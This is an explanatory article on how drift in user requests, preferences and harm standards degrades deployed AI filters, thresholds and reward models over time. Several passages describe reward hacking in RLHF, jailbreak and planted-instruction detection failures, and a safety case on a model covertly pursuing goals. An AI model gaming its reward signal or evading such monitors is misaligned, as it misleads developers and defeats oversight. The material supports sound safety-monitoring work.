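# Keeping deployed AI models safe as user requests and standards of harm change

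## Drift and the parts of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a trained model in everyday use, together with the filters, rules and records its operator keeps around it. The main part of a chatbot is a large language model, a neural network that continues text and whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called weights. Developers set those weights before release, using the requests, human judgements and rules about harm that they had at the time. After release, people ask for new things, come to like different answers and revise what counts as harmful. Such change over time is called drift. It matters for safety because a system can stop meeting its operator's standard even if it behaves exactly as it did when it was tested.

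### From prompt to response

A user's message, along with the conversation and instructions before it, forms the prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one, so the same question can bring different answers. Researchers call this learned behaviour the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. A company's usage policy, by contrast, is a text, and "written safety rules" is a clearer name for it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, sets out prohibited and restricted uses of the company's models.

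Most large operators also run a safety filter, a separate classifier that scores a prompt or response for harm and blocks it when the score reaches a threshold. Filters take computing time, so operators often run them in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more computing. In one version, about a tenth of traffic reached the second classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for biological and cyber risks. A fast classifier picks out conversations on those topics, and a second model then places each response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks those that are high-risk. Accounts that repeatedly cross risk thresholds can face review, tighter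 settings or a ban.

The last part is the feedback record, which consists of blocked items, user complaints, ratings and reviewers' verdicts. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), staff who find harmful outputs can update the reward models used in training or adjust the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. OpenAI built test sets from failures it had observed in use, and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. The record is incomplete, however, because a harmful response that the filter misses enters it only if somebody notices.

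### How training shapes the policy

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers supply prompts paired with good responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make such responses more likely.

For many qualities, such as tact or clarity, people find it easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one. Developers therefore train a reward model. Annotators choose between two responses, a and a′, to the same prompt x, and the reward model learns a score r that predicts their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as the common choice:

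probability that a beats a′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, a′))))

Equal scores mean an even chance; a lead of two points means that annotators should pick a about 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses those scores to train the policy. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want. If training for high scores moves the policy too far, it can produce responses that the reward model overrates, which is one form of reward hacking. In Lambert's formulation, the developer maximises the average score minus β times a measure of the distance between the new policy and the old one, so a larger β keeps the two closer together.

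In the standard RLHF setup, Lambert explains, the prompts come from a training dataset and the model's response has no influence on the next prompt. The trained model is therefore good on average on a fixed sample of requests, as judged by annotators in the past. Offline RLHF uses only preference data collected in advance, while online RLHF gathers more comparisons during training. A developer can also repeat the whole process, using the updated model's outputs and new human comparisons to refine the reward model, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes. Neither the data collection nor the retraining happens automatically once the model is deployed.

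### The notation

At time t a prompt x arrives from the prompt distribution P_t, the relative frequency of the different requests in that period. The policy π gives a response a. The reward r_t(x, a) measures how much people at time t value that response, and the harm judgement h_t(x, a) equals 1 if the response breaks the safety standard then in force and 0 if it does not. The operator wants to

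maximise E[r_t(x, a)] subject to E[h_t(x, a)] ≤ α,

where E is the average over prompts from P_t and responses from π, and α is the largest tolerable rate of harm. With α = 0.001, one response in a thousand may break the standard. Keeping reward and harm in separate functions follows *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains one model for each, in the tradition of constrained reinforcement learning, where every cost has its own limit.

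A filter changes the constraint slightly, because harm counts only when the response gets through. If s(x, a) is the filter's score and τ its threshold, the average uses h_t(x, a) when s(x, a) < τ and zero otherwise. This is a simplification, since blocking a response can also harm a user, for example in a conversation about self-harm. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how its models should respond in such conversations, partly so that they would not simply refuse to engage. An average also doesn't show how harm is distributed among users, so a system can stay under α while most of its violations affect one small group.

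### Three things that move

P_t, h_t and r_t can each change while the weights stay put.

Covariate shift is a change in P_t alone. A chatbot receives far more questions about deductions in the week before a tax deadline than in summer, but a bad answer is just as bad at either time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) applies the idea to language models by comparing prompts received after deployment with those used in fine-tuning.

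Concept drift is a change in h_t. Suppose a bank allows its chatbot to recommend particular funds, then forbids it in March. The same exchange is acceptable in February and a violation in April. Changes in word meaning can also cause concept drift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good, which can reverse the correct reading of the same message.

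Preference drift is a change in r_t. For example, students who used to rate long answers with headings above short ones may prefer three plain sentences after a year of reading answers on their phones, even though both kinds of answer are harmless.

Papers use these terms differently. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates the competing names and lists "concept drift" both for a change in the correct label of an input and for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, show why kinds of drift can be hard to tell apart even when the terms are fixed. An unobserved cause can influence both the input and the outcome. When that cause becomes more or less common, the observed relation between input and outcome changes even though the mechanism behind it has not. For example,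 both owners and thieves ask "How do I unlock this phone?", and an operator can't tell from the text which one is asking. If thieves become a larger share of the people asking, the same answer does more harm on average, even though the rules and the prompt are unchanged. Barboza and colleagues point out that observational data alone cannot distinguish this from a real change in the mechanism. An operator may therefore know that harm is rising without knowing which fix is needed.

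Drift also varies in speed. Sudden drift happens at a point in time, such as when a new rule takes effect. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist, and the new one becomes more common. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also describes incremental drift, in which the old pattern changes into the new one through intermediate stages with no clear boundary. Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, as happens with exam seasons, elections and tax deadlines. An operator who has discarded last year's settings has to relearn them, and *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) recommends keeping a repository of earlier models for when old patterns return.

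### Counting errors

On a hypothetical day, a chatbot drafts 10,000 responses and a filter checks each one. Reviewers later judge them all by the rules in force that day.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Within the rules | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of rule-breaking responses that the filter passes, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate measures over-blocking. It is the share of permitted responses that the filter blocks, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Because permitted responses are so much more common, more than half of that day's blocks are mistakes. The violation rate is the share of all items on which the whole system breaks the standard, here 20 of 10,000, or 0.2%. If twice as many drafts broke the rules the next day, the violation rate would double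 to 0.4% even though the filter's error rates stayed the same.

Small differences in these rates have large effects in practice. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter whose 1% false positive rate sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts. A 1.5% rate would send 750, and a threshold tuned on validation data can easily miss its target by that much once the filter is in use. The kind of violation matters even more, so an error rate means little unless it is reported with the population it was measured on. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a content filter from Meta, and found that it missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of planted instructions meant to mislead AI agents. Its false block rates on the two sets were nearly the same (9% and 10%).

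Developers sometimes report a refusal rate, the share of all traffic that a filter stops. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their early versions so that the filter refused 0.1% of WildChat, an older collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. A refusal rate can be calculated without reviewers, and the share of traffic wrongly blocked cannot exceed it, but it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the filter misses.

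A filter is calibrated if its scores match how often responses break the rules, so that about eight in ten responses with a score of 0.8 are violations. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups the scores into bands and averages the gap between the score and the true share of violations. A filter can rank responses well and still be poorly calibrated. In the tests in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers but gave less reliable probabilities. Even the best-calibrated filter, the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, had an average error of 0.0875, or almost nine percentage points. An operator who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm may therefore set the threshold in the wrong place.

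### What an operator can change

The threshold is the quickest part to change because it is a number stored outside the model. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open filter, each category of harm has its own threshold, which the developers set after training and the server loads at run time. An operator could tighten one category within minutes. But changing a threshold only trades missed harms against over-blocking. If a new kind of harmful response gets the same low scores as ordinary conversation, no threshold can separate the two.

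When user requests or standards of harm change, the operator may have to retrain the filter. This requires new labelled examples and a check that the new version still catches what the old one caught. A filter may also depend on the model it guards. Some of OpenAI's classifiers use patterns in the model's internal activity. These patterns differ between models, so the company trains and tunes these classifiers again for each one.

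Written rules are the easiest part of the system to revise as text, but an edit has an effect only where something applies the new wording, such as a reviewer, a system prompt, or a filter that takes the rules as part of its input. A filter trained on examples labelled under the old rules continues to enforce them. The edit also makes the feedback record out of date, because past verdicts were based on the old rules, and loose wording can cause new errors on the day it takes effect.

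Changing the weights takes longest and affects the most behaviour. It can teach the model a distinction that no filter captures, but it can also change behaviour unintentionally, so the developer has to repeat the safety tests. Developers can avoid the delay by training alternatives in advance. For example, OpenAI taught GPT-6 Astra a second, more conservative refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky without retraining the model.

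Any of these parts can change after every item or in batches. A method that updates after each item follows drift closely and needs little storage, but it also reacts to noise, lets malicious users steer it through their feedback, and leaves no time for testing between updates. Periodic retraining allows a full evaluation before each release, but the system becomes outdated between releases. A third option is to update when a drift detector, a kind of statistical alarm, goes off. The survey on imbalanced data streams warns that changes in the inputs alone can set off such alarms and trigger resource-intensive updates that the system did not need. It seems sensible to adjust a threshold often, within limits, and to change weights rarely, after testing.

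### What keeps a safety claim valid

As requests and standards change, the claim that "the model is safe" can be checked later only if it names a standard (which version of which rules), a population (which users, prompts and products) and a period. YouTube's violation rate is a useful example from outside AI chat. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* estimates the share of video views in a given quarter, excluding spam, that go to videos breaking the site's guidelines. Reviewers judge a random sample of views, so the estimate includes material that the automatic systems missed. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that the rate rose slightly when YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025. A reader who did not know about the rule change might have concluded that enforcement had got worse.

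OpenAI cautions that results from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones because its policies, graders and datasets change. It also cautions that error rates on its deliberately hard test prompts do not represent average traffic. The product around the model changes too. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists new model versions from the provider, edited prompt templates and updated reference documents, all of which can alter behaviour without a visible change to the product's code.

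A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and it can include these conditions. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) ask developers in *Safety cases for frontier AI* to specify the system and its deployment, which changes the argument covers, which changes would require a new argument, and a time limit, such as two years. After release, the developer should track the quantities the argument depends on. If the argument relies on the model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, someone has to measure the actual rate in use.

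Practice lags behind this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers found no definition of "severe harm", so they had to supply one, and no clear account of who inside Google would use the model. They also asked the developer to state and justify how long the argument would remain valid, and to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because the developer was working to improve some of the abilities the argument relied on the model lacking.

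## How user requests and standards of harm change

Operators can see every request their systems receive, but everyone else depends on a few published samples. Most come from the operators, which use a language model to sort messages by topic and publish the percentage in each. Academic researchers work with smaller logs that users agreed to share.

### What people ask

The largest study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), classified one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, compares shorter periods. The March report (Anthropic, 2026) compares a sample of conversations from one week in February with usage the previous November.

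Two academic studies each follow individual users over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses ChatGPT histories that 300 participants requested under European data protection law and donated. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) examines people who had recently started using Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

| Study | Sample | Change | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
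| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.1 million ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to June 2025 | In the year from July 2024: writing 36% to 24%, seeking information 14% to 24%, technical help 12% to about 5%, images and other media 2% to just over 7% | Business and education plans, minors, logged-out users, people who opted out of training, banned accounts, deleted conversations |
| Anthropic | About a million conversations, 5–12 February 2026, compared with November 2025 | On Claude.ai: coursework 19% to 12%, personal use 35% to 42%, ten most common tasks 24% to 19% | The weeks between the two samples |
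| Karnam and colleagues | 135,000 ChatGPT conversations, January 2023 to October 2025 | From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, in relative terms: health +33%, mental health +19%, role play +186%, programming −52% | Anyone with under 100 conversations or 90 days of activity; residents of all but five countries |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | 175,000 Bing Copilot conversations, April to September 2024 | Simple lookup 62.4% to 49.2%, more complex information gathering 12.7% to 19.2%, text generation 6.1% to 11.6% | Non-English interfaces; anyone who had used Copilot in the preceding three months |

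The number of requests of one kind can grow even as their share of all requests falls. Technical help's share of ChatGPT messages fell by more than half in a year when total messages grew more than fivefold, so the number of technical help requests roughly doubled. If the system's error rate on them stayed the same, the number of errors roughly doubled too.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the monthly ChatGPT series to September 2026. Like the earlier data, it excludes Codex, the company's coding agent, and business accounts, for which OpenAI publishes separate figures. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), multimedia reached 7.8% of messages after the release of a new image model in April 2026, only slightly above its mid-2025 level.

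The studies differ more in levels than in trends. Chatterji and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role play 0.4%. Among the donated histories, mental health made up 5.7% of conversations and role play 6.4%. These figures are not directly comparable because the donors were heavy users, the categories differ, and one study counted messages while the other counted conversations. Automatic labelling also adds error. When Karnam and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that GPT-4o had assigned the right topic 70% of the time. Trends within a study are probably more reliable than levels because the same classifier labelled the whole period.

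Many researchers use WildChat, a dataset of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), its largest public release covers April 2023 to July 2025 and excludes conversations flagged as toxic. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat over-represents expert users. They analysed only conversations from before September 2024 because the later months contain so many automated, near-identical prompts.

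WildChat's public release leaves out toxic conversations, and OpenAI's sample leaves out banned accounts and minors. These are the parts of the traffic a safety team most needs to follow. The samples show what ordinary adults ask about, but not whether harmful requests are becoming more common. Attack prompts also change for different reasons than ordinary requests do.

### Why requests change

New users account for much of the change in how people use some products. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users kept their habits, and that changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes in individuals. The difference came from newcomers, who used Copilot differently from earlier adopters. ChatGPT's user base is also changing. OpenAI reports that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*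 (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English make up over half of active users.

Chatterji and colleagues reached a different conclusion about ChatGPT. Non-work messages rose from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025, mainly because usage changed within each cohort of people who signed up in the same period. Both findings can be true, because a cohort's mix can shift without anyone changing their habits if members who use ChatGPT for work send fewer messages and other members send more. OpenAI also found that users had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up. But that count is cumulative, so it cannot fall, and it is weak evidence of what a typical user asks on a typical day. The distinction matters in practice because an operator can look for the change first in new accounts if newcomers bring it.

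New features also change what people ask for. Multimedia requests to ChatGPT jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI released new image generation, then fell, but stayed well above their earlier level. Sometimes a new product moves requests elsewhere. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the traffic developers send to Claude through their own software. An operator who monitored only the chatbot might mistake this shift for a drop in demand for programming help.

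Some changes in user requests follow the calendar. Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day for its June report and found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support and medical advice. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Two days later they had dropped sharply. Comparing single weeks can therefore make a seasonal change look like a trend, and Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays. Averaging can hide short changes. Chatterji and colleagues plot topics as 28-day averages, in which a two-day surge after a news event would barely show.

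Longer tasks change the form of requests as well as their subject. An AI agent works through many steps, such as editing files and running programs, with little supervision. When people write a blog post with Claude in a chat, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with a single human prompt in the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The jobs are also getting bigger. Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, based on what freelancers charge for similar work. For safety reviewers, this means a short, harmless-looking prompt can start a long series of actions, any of which could be harmful.

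Users also get ideas for what to ask next from the model. In the donated histories, the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Some of the change in requests therefore starts with the model, which makes it harder to treat users' preferences as independent of it.

### Dated changes in the rules

Changes in written rules are easier to trace than changes in requests because the rules have effective dates. Anthropic's June 2024 usage policy applied to "anyone who uses Anthropic's products and services". A later version applies to anyone "who submits inputs" and lists the groups this includes, such as people using other companies' products built on Claude. This change seems to clarify who must follow the rules without prohibiting anything new.

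Anthropic (2025) changed more in the revision that took effect on 15 September 2025, adding material on cybersecurity and agents and citing rapid advances in what agents could do. It also narrowed its ban on all lobbying and campaign content after users complained that the ban got in the way of policy research and civic education. The new rule prohibits only uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. It could allow an openly signed letter urging a legislator to support a bill, which the old rule could have prohibited. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* also reported the change to the political rules.

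A stricter rule followed in 2026. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026) reported that Anthropic would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from 12 November. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, gives the same date for a newer version of the policy. The ban covers extreme cases and leaves out ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. People disagree about whether a model can be harmed at all, but the operator's standard still changed, and some conversations that had been acceptable became violations.

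OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for how models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the version of 18 August 2026 gives more detail than its predecessor on appropriate relationships between the assistant and teenagers, and on how to handle a question that rests on a false premise. It adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. It also drops guidance written for models that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That guidance was out of date because the models had changed, regardless of any change in society's view of harm.

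### Why standards change

A harmless request can become dangerous as models become more capable. Asking a chatbot to find flaws in a company's software carried little risk when chatbots were bad at it. The request becomes more dangerous because newer models can give better responses, even if people's judgement of how harmful any particular response is stays the same. Concern about capability is also a reason GPT-6 Astra has separate biological and cyber filters. An operator with one policy for all its models may hold an old model to a rule written for newer ones.

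The effect of incidents on policy is harder to trace. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to update the rules as it learned about "unanticipated risks from our users", and in its 2025 announcement it mentioned misuse it had already found. But a new model, a lawsuit and a product launch can all come shortly before the same revision, and outsiders can rarely tell which led to a given clause.

Changes in law have clearer dates. The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The amendment containing it had been in force since 27 July, so operators had about four months to prepare (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*,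 July 2026). An operator whose own rules already prohibited such images may have had little to change. The same amendment postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A record of legal rules therefore needs to include the date each rule starts to apply, which may be much later than its adoption and can change.

Standards also differ between groups of users at the same time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two levels of access for approved cybersecurity defenders. In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating vulnerabilities and reproducing them in authorised test environments. The same request can be acceptable from an approved tester but not from an anonymous account. The rules for teenagers, by contrast, restrict conversations that are allowed for adults. If OpenAI approves more testers, the share of vulnerability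 requests that it allows will rise even though no rule has changed. If a classifier's input doesn't include who is asking, this rise would look like concept drift.

### Changed, clarified or disputed

Counting edits is a poor way to measure changes in a standard. On 6 March 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) logged a change to Anthropic's usage policy that only removed a subtitle. A week earlier, it had filed an entry under "Acceptable use change", although the policy had stayed the same. That entry was about a dispute over the existing rules, in which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

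A developer's claim that it has only clarified a rule also needs checking, and dated labels make this possible. Suppose an operator keeps 100 borderline exchanges and asks ten reviewers to judge them. It randomly assigns five reviewers to the rule's old wording and five to the new wording, because anyone who used both might remember their first verdict. It records the date, the reviewer, the rule version and the type of user with each verdict.

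If the majority verdict differs between the two texts on 20 exchanges, far more than two panels using the same text would produce by chance, the standard has probably changed. If the majorities match but many more verdicts are unanimous under the new text, the edit clarified the rule. If both panels remain split, the reviewers probably disagree about the harm itself. The operator can repeat the exercise a year later with the same text and comparable reviewers. A shift in verdicts would then mean that people had begun to read the same words differently, which a log of edits would not show.

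The line between changing a standard and clarifying it is not sharp. Clearer wording can turn a 3–2 vote for allowing a response into a 5–0 vote against it. A filter trained on the old majority is then wrong about that response, even if the developer calls the edit a clarification.

Ordinary disagreement between reviewers can also be large enough to look like drift. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether a chatbot had completed the user's task, and the two agreed on only 62% of the sample. Judging harm is a different task, but the result suggests that operators should check how often reviewers agree before concluding that a change in verdicts reflects a change in the standard.

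Outsiders have some of the material they would need for such a test. When OpenAI released the Model Spec into the public domain, it said it planned to publish new versions regularly in a public repository. It also released the prompts it had used to evaluate models against the text. Researchers could use these to tie each label to a dated version, but they lack matching data from everyday use. The usage studies report topics and tasks, but not how many messages broke the rules in force at the time. Researchers can tell from public data when Anthropic loosened its rule on political content, but not how many real requests the change affected.

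## How an unchanged model falls out of step

A model with fixed weights can break the rules more often as requests and standards change, and its filters and reward models can become outdated in the same way.

### A riskier mix of requests

Suppose ordinary requests make up 99% of a chatbot's traffic, and the chatbot breaks the rules on 0.02% of them. The remaining 1% are risky, and on those it breaks the rules 3% of the time. The overall violation rate is

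0.99 × 0.02% + 0.01 × 3% ≈ 0.05%.

If risky requests grow to 5% of traffic, the rate becomes

0.95 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 3% ≈ 0.17%.

The chatbot handles each kind of request as well as before, yet violations have more than tripled. An operator with a limit of α = 0.1% would exceed it once risky requests reached about 2.7% of traffic. Overall statistics may barely change, since 95% of requests are still ordinary. *DriftGuard* (2026) found a similar problem in Civil Comments, a collection of dated online comments. Signals of harm to identity groups changed over time, but the overall measure of drift never triggered its alarm.

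An operator who knows the violation rate for each kind of request can calculate the effect of a new mix in advance, but correcting for it can leave many requests unanswered. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when they are confident enough, using CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. Requests outside the assistant's scope made up about 6% of the evaluation data. When they rose to 30%, the share of answers that were correct fell to 75%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix brought that share back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

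Reweighting also assumes that each kind of request stays as risky as it was. The 3% in the example is an average, and it would rise if harder risky requests replaced easier ones. When *Available Guardrails* changed the correct answers but kept the mix of requests the same, reweighting had nothing to correct. New labels brought accuracy back to 91% after a small change, but the system then answered only about half as many requests. After a change twice as large, it answered none.

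### Scores that no longer match the risk

A filter's threshold is useful only while a given score keeps its meaning. Suppose one filter covers fraud and medical advice and blocks any response that scores 0.5 or more. Its scores are accurate at release. A year later, fraudulent messages read more like ordinary business letters, and nurses have begun asking about doses in words that the filter associates with overdoses. The same threshold may now let fraud through and block harmless answers to nurses.

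| | At release, either category | Fraud, a year later | Medical advice, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations among the 900 low scores | 9 | 45 | 9 |
| Violations among the 100 high scores | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Violations the filter misses | 9 | 45 | 9 |
| Permitted responses it blocks | 20 | 20 | 70 |

The filter now misses five times as much fraud and wrongly blocks more than three times as many medical responses. No single threshold fixes both problems. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the missed fraud would block everything, while raising it enough to let the nurses' answers through would release the 80 fraudulent responses that the filter still catches. If each category had its own threshold, the operator could raise only the medical one, but that would let through 30 harmful responses along with the 70 permitted ones.

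A simple correction exists when violations have become more or less common but otherwise look the same as before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast classifiers, describes it as a shift in log-odds. If p is the old score, q the corrected one, and b and b′ the old and new shares of violations, then

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(b′ / (1 − b′)) − ln(b / (1 − b)).

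If violations rise from 1% to 5% of responses, the operator should read a score of 0.5 as 0.84. The formula would not correct the fraud and medical scores above, because in those cases the violations or the permitted responses themselves have changed.

Filters are often poorly calibrated even without drift. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine filters on twelve datasets. Llama-Guard's expected calibration error on prompts ranged from 9% to 68%, depending on the dataset. Its error on chatbot responses ranged from 10.5% for those written by Llama 2 to 49.4% for those written by Solar.

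Some filters are hard to recalibrate because they score almost every item zero or one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a filter that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only filter had a calibration error of 4.3%. The reasoning filter gave 99.8% of items a score of zero or one, and it lost about 90% of its recall (the share of violations it catches) when it had to keep false positives to 1%.

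Thresholds also transfer badly between datasets. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that use a model's internal activity to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its safety training. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, their main detector flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the chat model. The threshold was based on only 200 prompts, but chance alone would explain a rate of no more than about 9%.

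Resetting the threshold using real users' prompts brought false positives back to about 5% but let many attacks through. On Llama 2, average detection across twelve kinds of attack fell from 97% to 57%. On Llama 3, the detector caught 0.2% of one kind. Those attacks scored higher than harmless prompts in 92% of random pairings, but their scores were just below the new threshold.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found the same problem in a text-similarity filter for AI agents. One threshold gave no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, but it flagged 8% of one model's new replies and 36% of the other's. The new replies differed in both request template and source format, so either could be the cause. In *UniGuard* (2026), a filter decided cases automatically when it was confident and passed the rest to a person or a stronger model. Its developers chose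 a threshold that let an uncalibrated version decide at least 80% of cases, but on three new benchmarks that version decided only 34% to 42%. Sending more cases for review is safer than missing harm, but the number sent would roughly triple.

These experiments used a changed dataset rather than traffic that had drifted over time, and the change was probably more abrupt than most operators would see in a month. They show that a threshold can fail on new material, but not how quickly it would fail in use.

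### Reward models on unfamiliar material

A deployed policy is no longer in training, so it cannot learn to exploit new errors in its reward model. However, it keeps the habits it learned from earlier errors, and unfamiliar requests can expose those habits. Operators who use a reward model to choose among candidate responses also depend on that model directly.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of a reward model for English summaries on material translated into French, Spanish and German. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3%, and translating the responses lowered it to 65.7%. Calibration error fell from 14.5% to 10.8% with translated prompts but rose to 20% with translated responses. The reward model was thus less accurate on unfamiliar responses and too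 confident about them.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The main models learned from a smaller model's labels. With standard training, they scored on average 1.0 percentage point below a benchmark model on their own dataset and 6.4 points below it on the others. Only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points came from the weaker labels, so a reward model trained on the datasets' own labels would still have lost about five points. The datasets differ in prompts, response styles, annotation methods and preferences, and the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed to the loss.

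A benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will handle next year's requests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models score about 20 points lower on its benchmark, which uses newly collected human prompts, than on the previous version. The new benchmark was also designed to be harder, so the new prompts alone don't explain the drop.

*RMGAP* (2026) comes closer to preference drift. It keeps the same four responses but changes what the user wants. For a question about armed robbery, for example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a workshop for teenagers. Four strong reward models averaged between 65% and 70%, and did only slightly better on the safety questions. If users came to prefer a different style without saying so in their prompts, a fixed reward model would have even less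 information about what they want.

Small changes in wording can matter more than a change of subject. *reWordBench* (2025) found that all the top reward models on the original RewardBench became unreliable after minor edits that preserved the meaning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared explicit reward models, which output a score, with implicit ones, which derive it from the probabilities a language model gives to a response. On familiar maths material, both kinds were right 97% of the time. When the wording changed, explicit models reached 99% and implicit ones fell to 52%. When the subject changed, implicit models did at least as well as explicit ones, so neither design is always more robust.

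Reward hacking, too, can begin with unfamiliar responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model learns from the starting policy's responses but then has to score responses from a policy that moves steadily away from that starting point. In one example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained hard to maximise those scores could raise them by apologising more, even when no apology was needed.

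In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this process on medical questions. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with GPT-4o mini grading each response against a fixed checklist. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's responses to a separate set of medical questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240. GPT-4o mini's score then kept rising to 72%, while the stronger judge's fell from its peak of 31% to an average of 28% over the last 200 steps. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the other rose.

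The reward on the training questions averaged 98% in the last 200 steps of the medical run, so a developer who watched only that number would have released a worse model than the one from step 240. When Yang and colleagues left out a random part of the checklist at each step, the late scores were two points higher on medicine and seven points higher on science, but scores still fell from their peaks.

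Reward hacking doesn't always appear. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a reward designed to reflect its own uncertainty stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. The training used questions with an answer key, which may make it harder for empty but pleasing responses to score well. The runs were also short, and the scores in the medical experiment diverged only much later, although step counts are not strictly comparable between setups.

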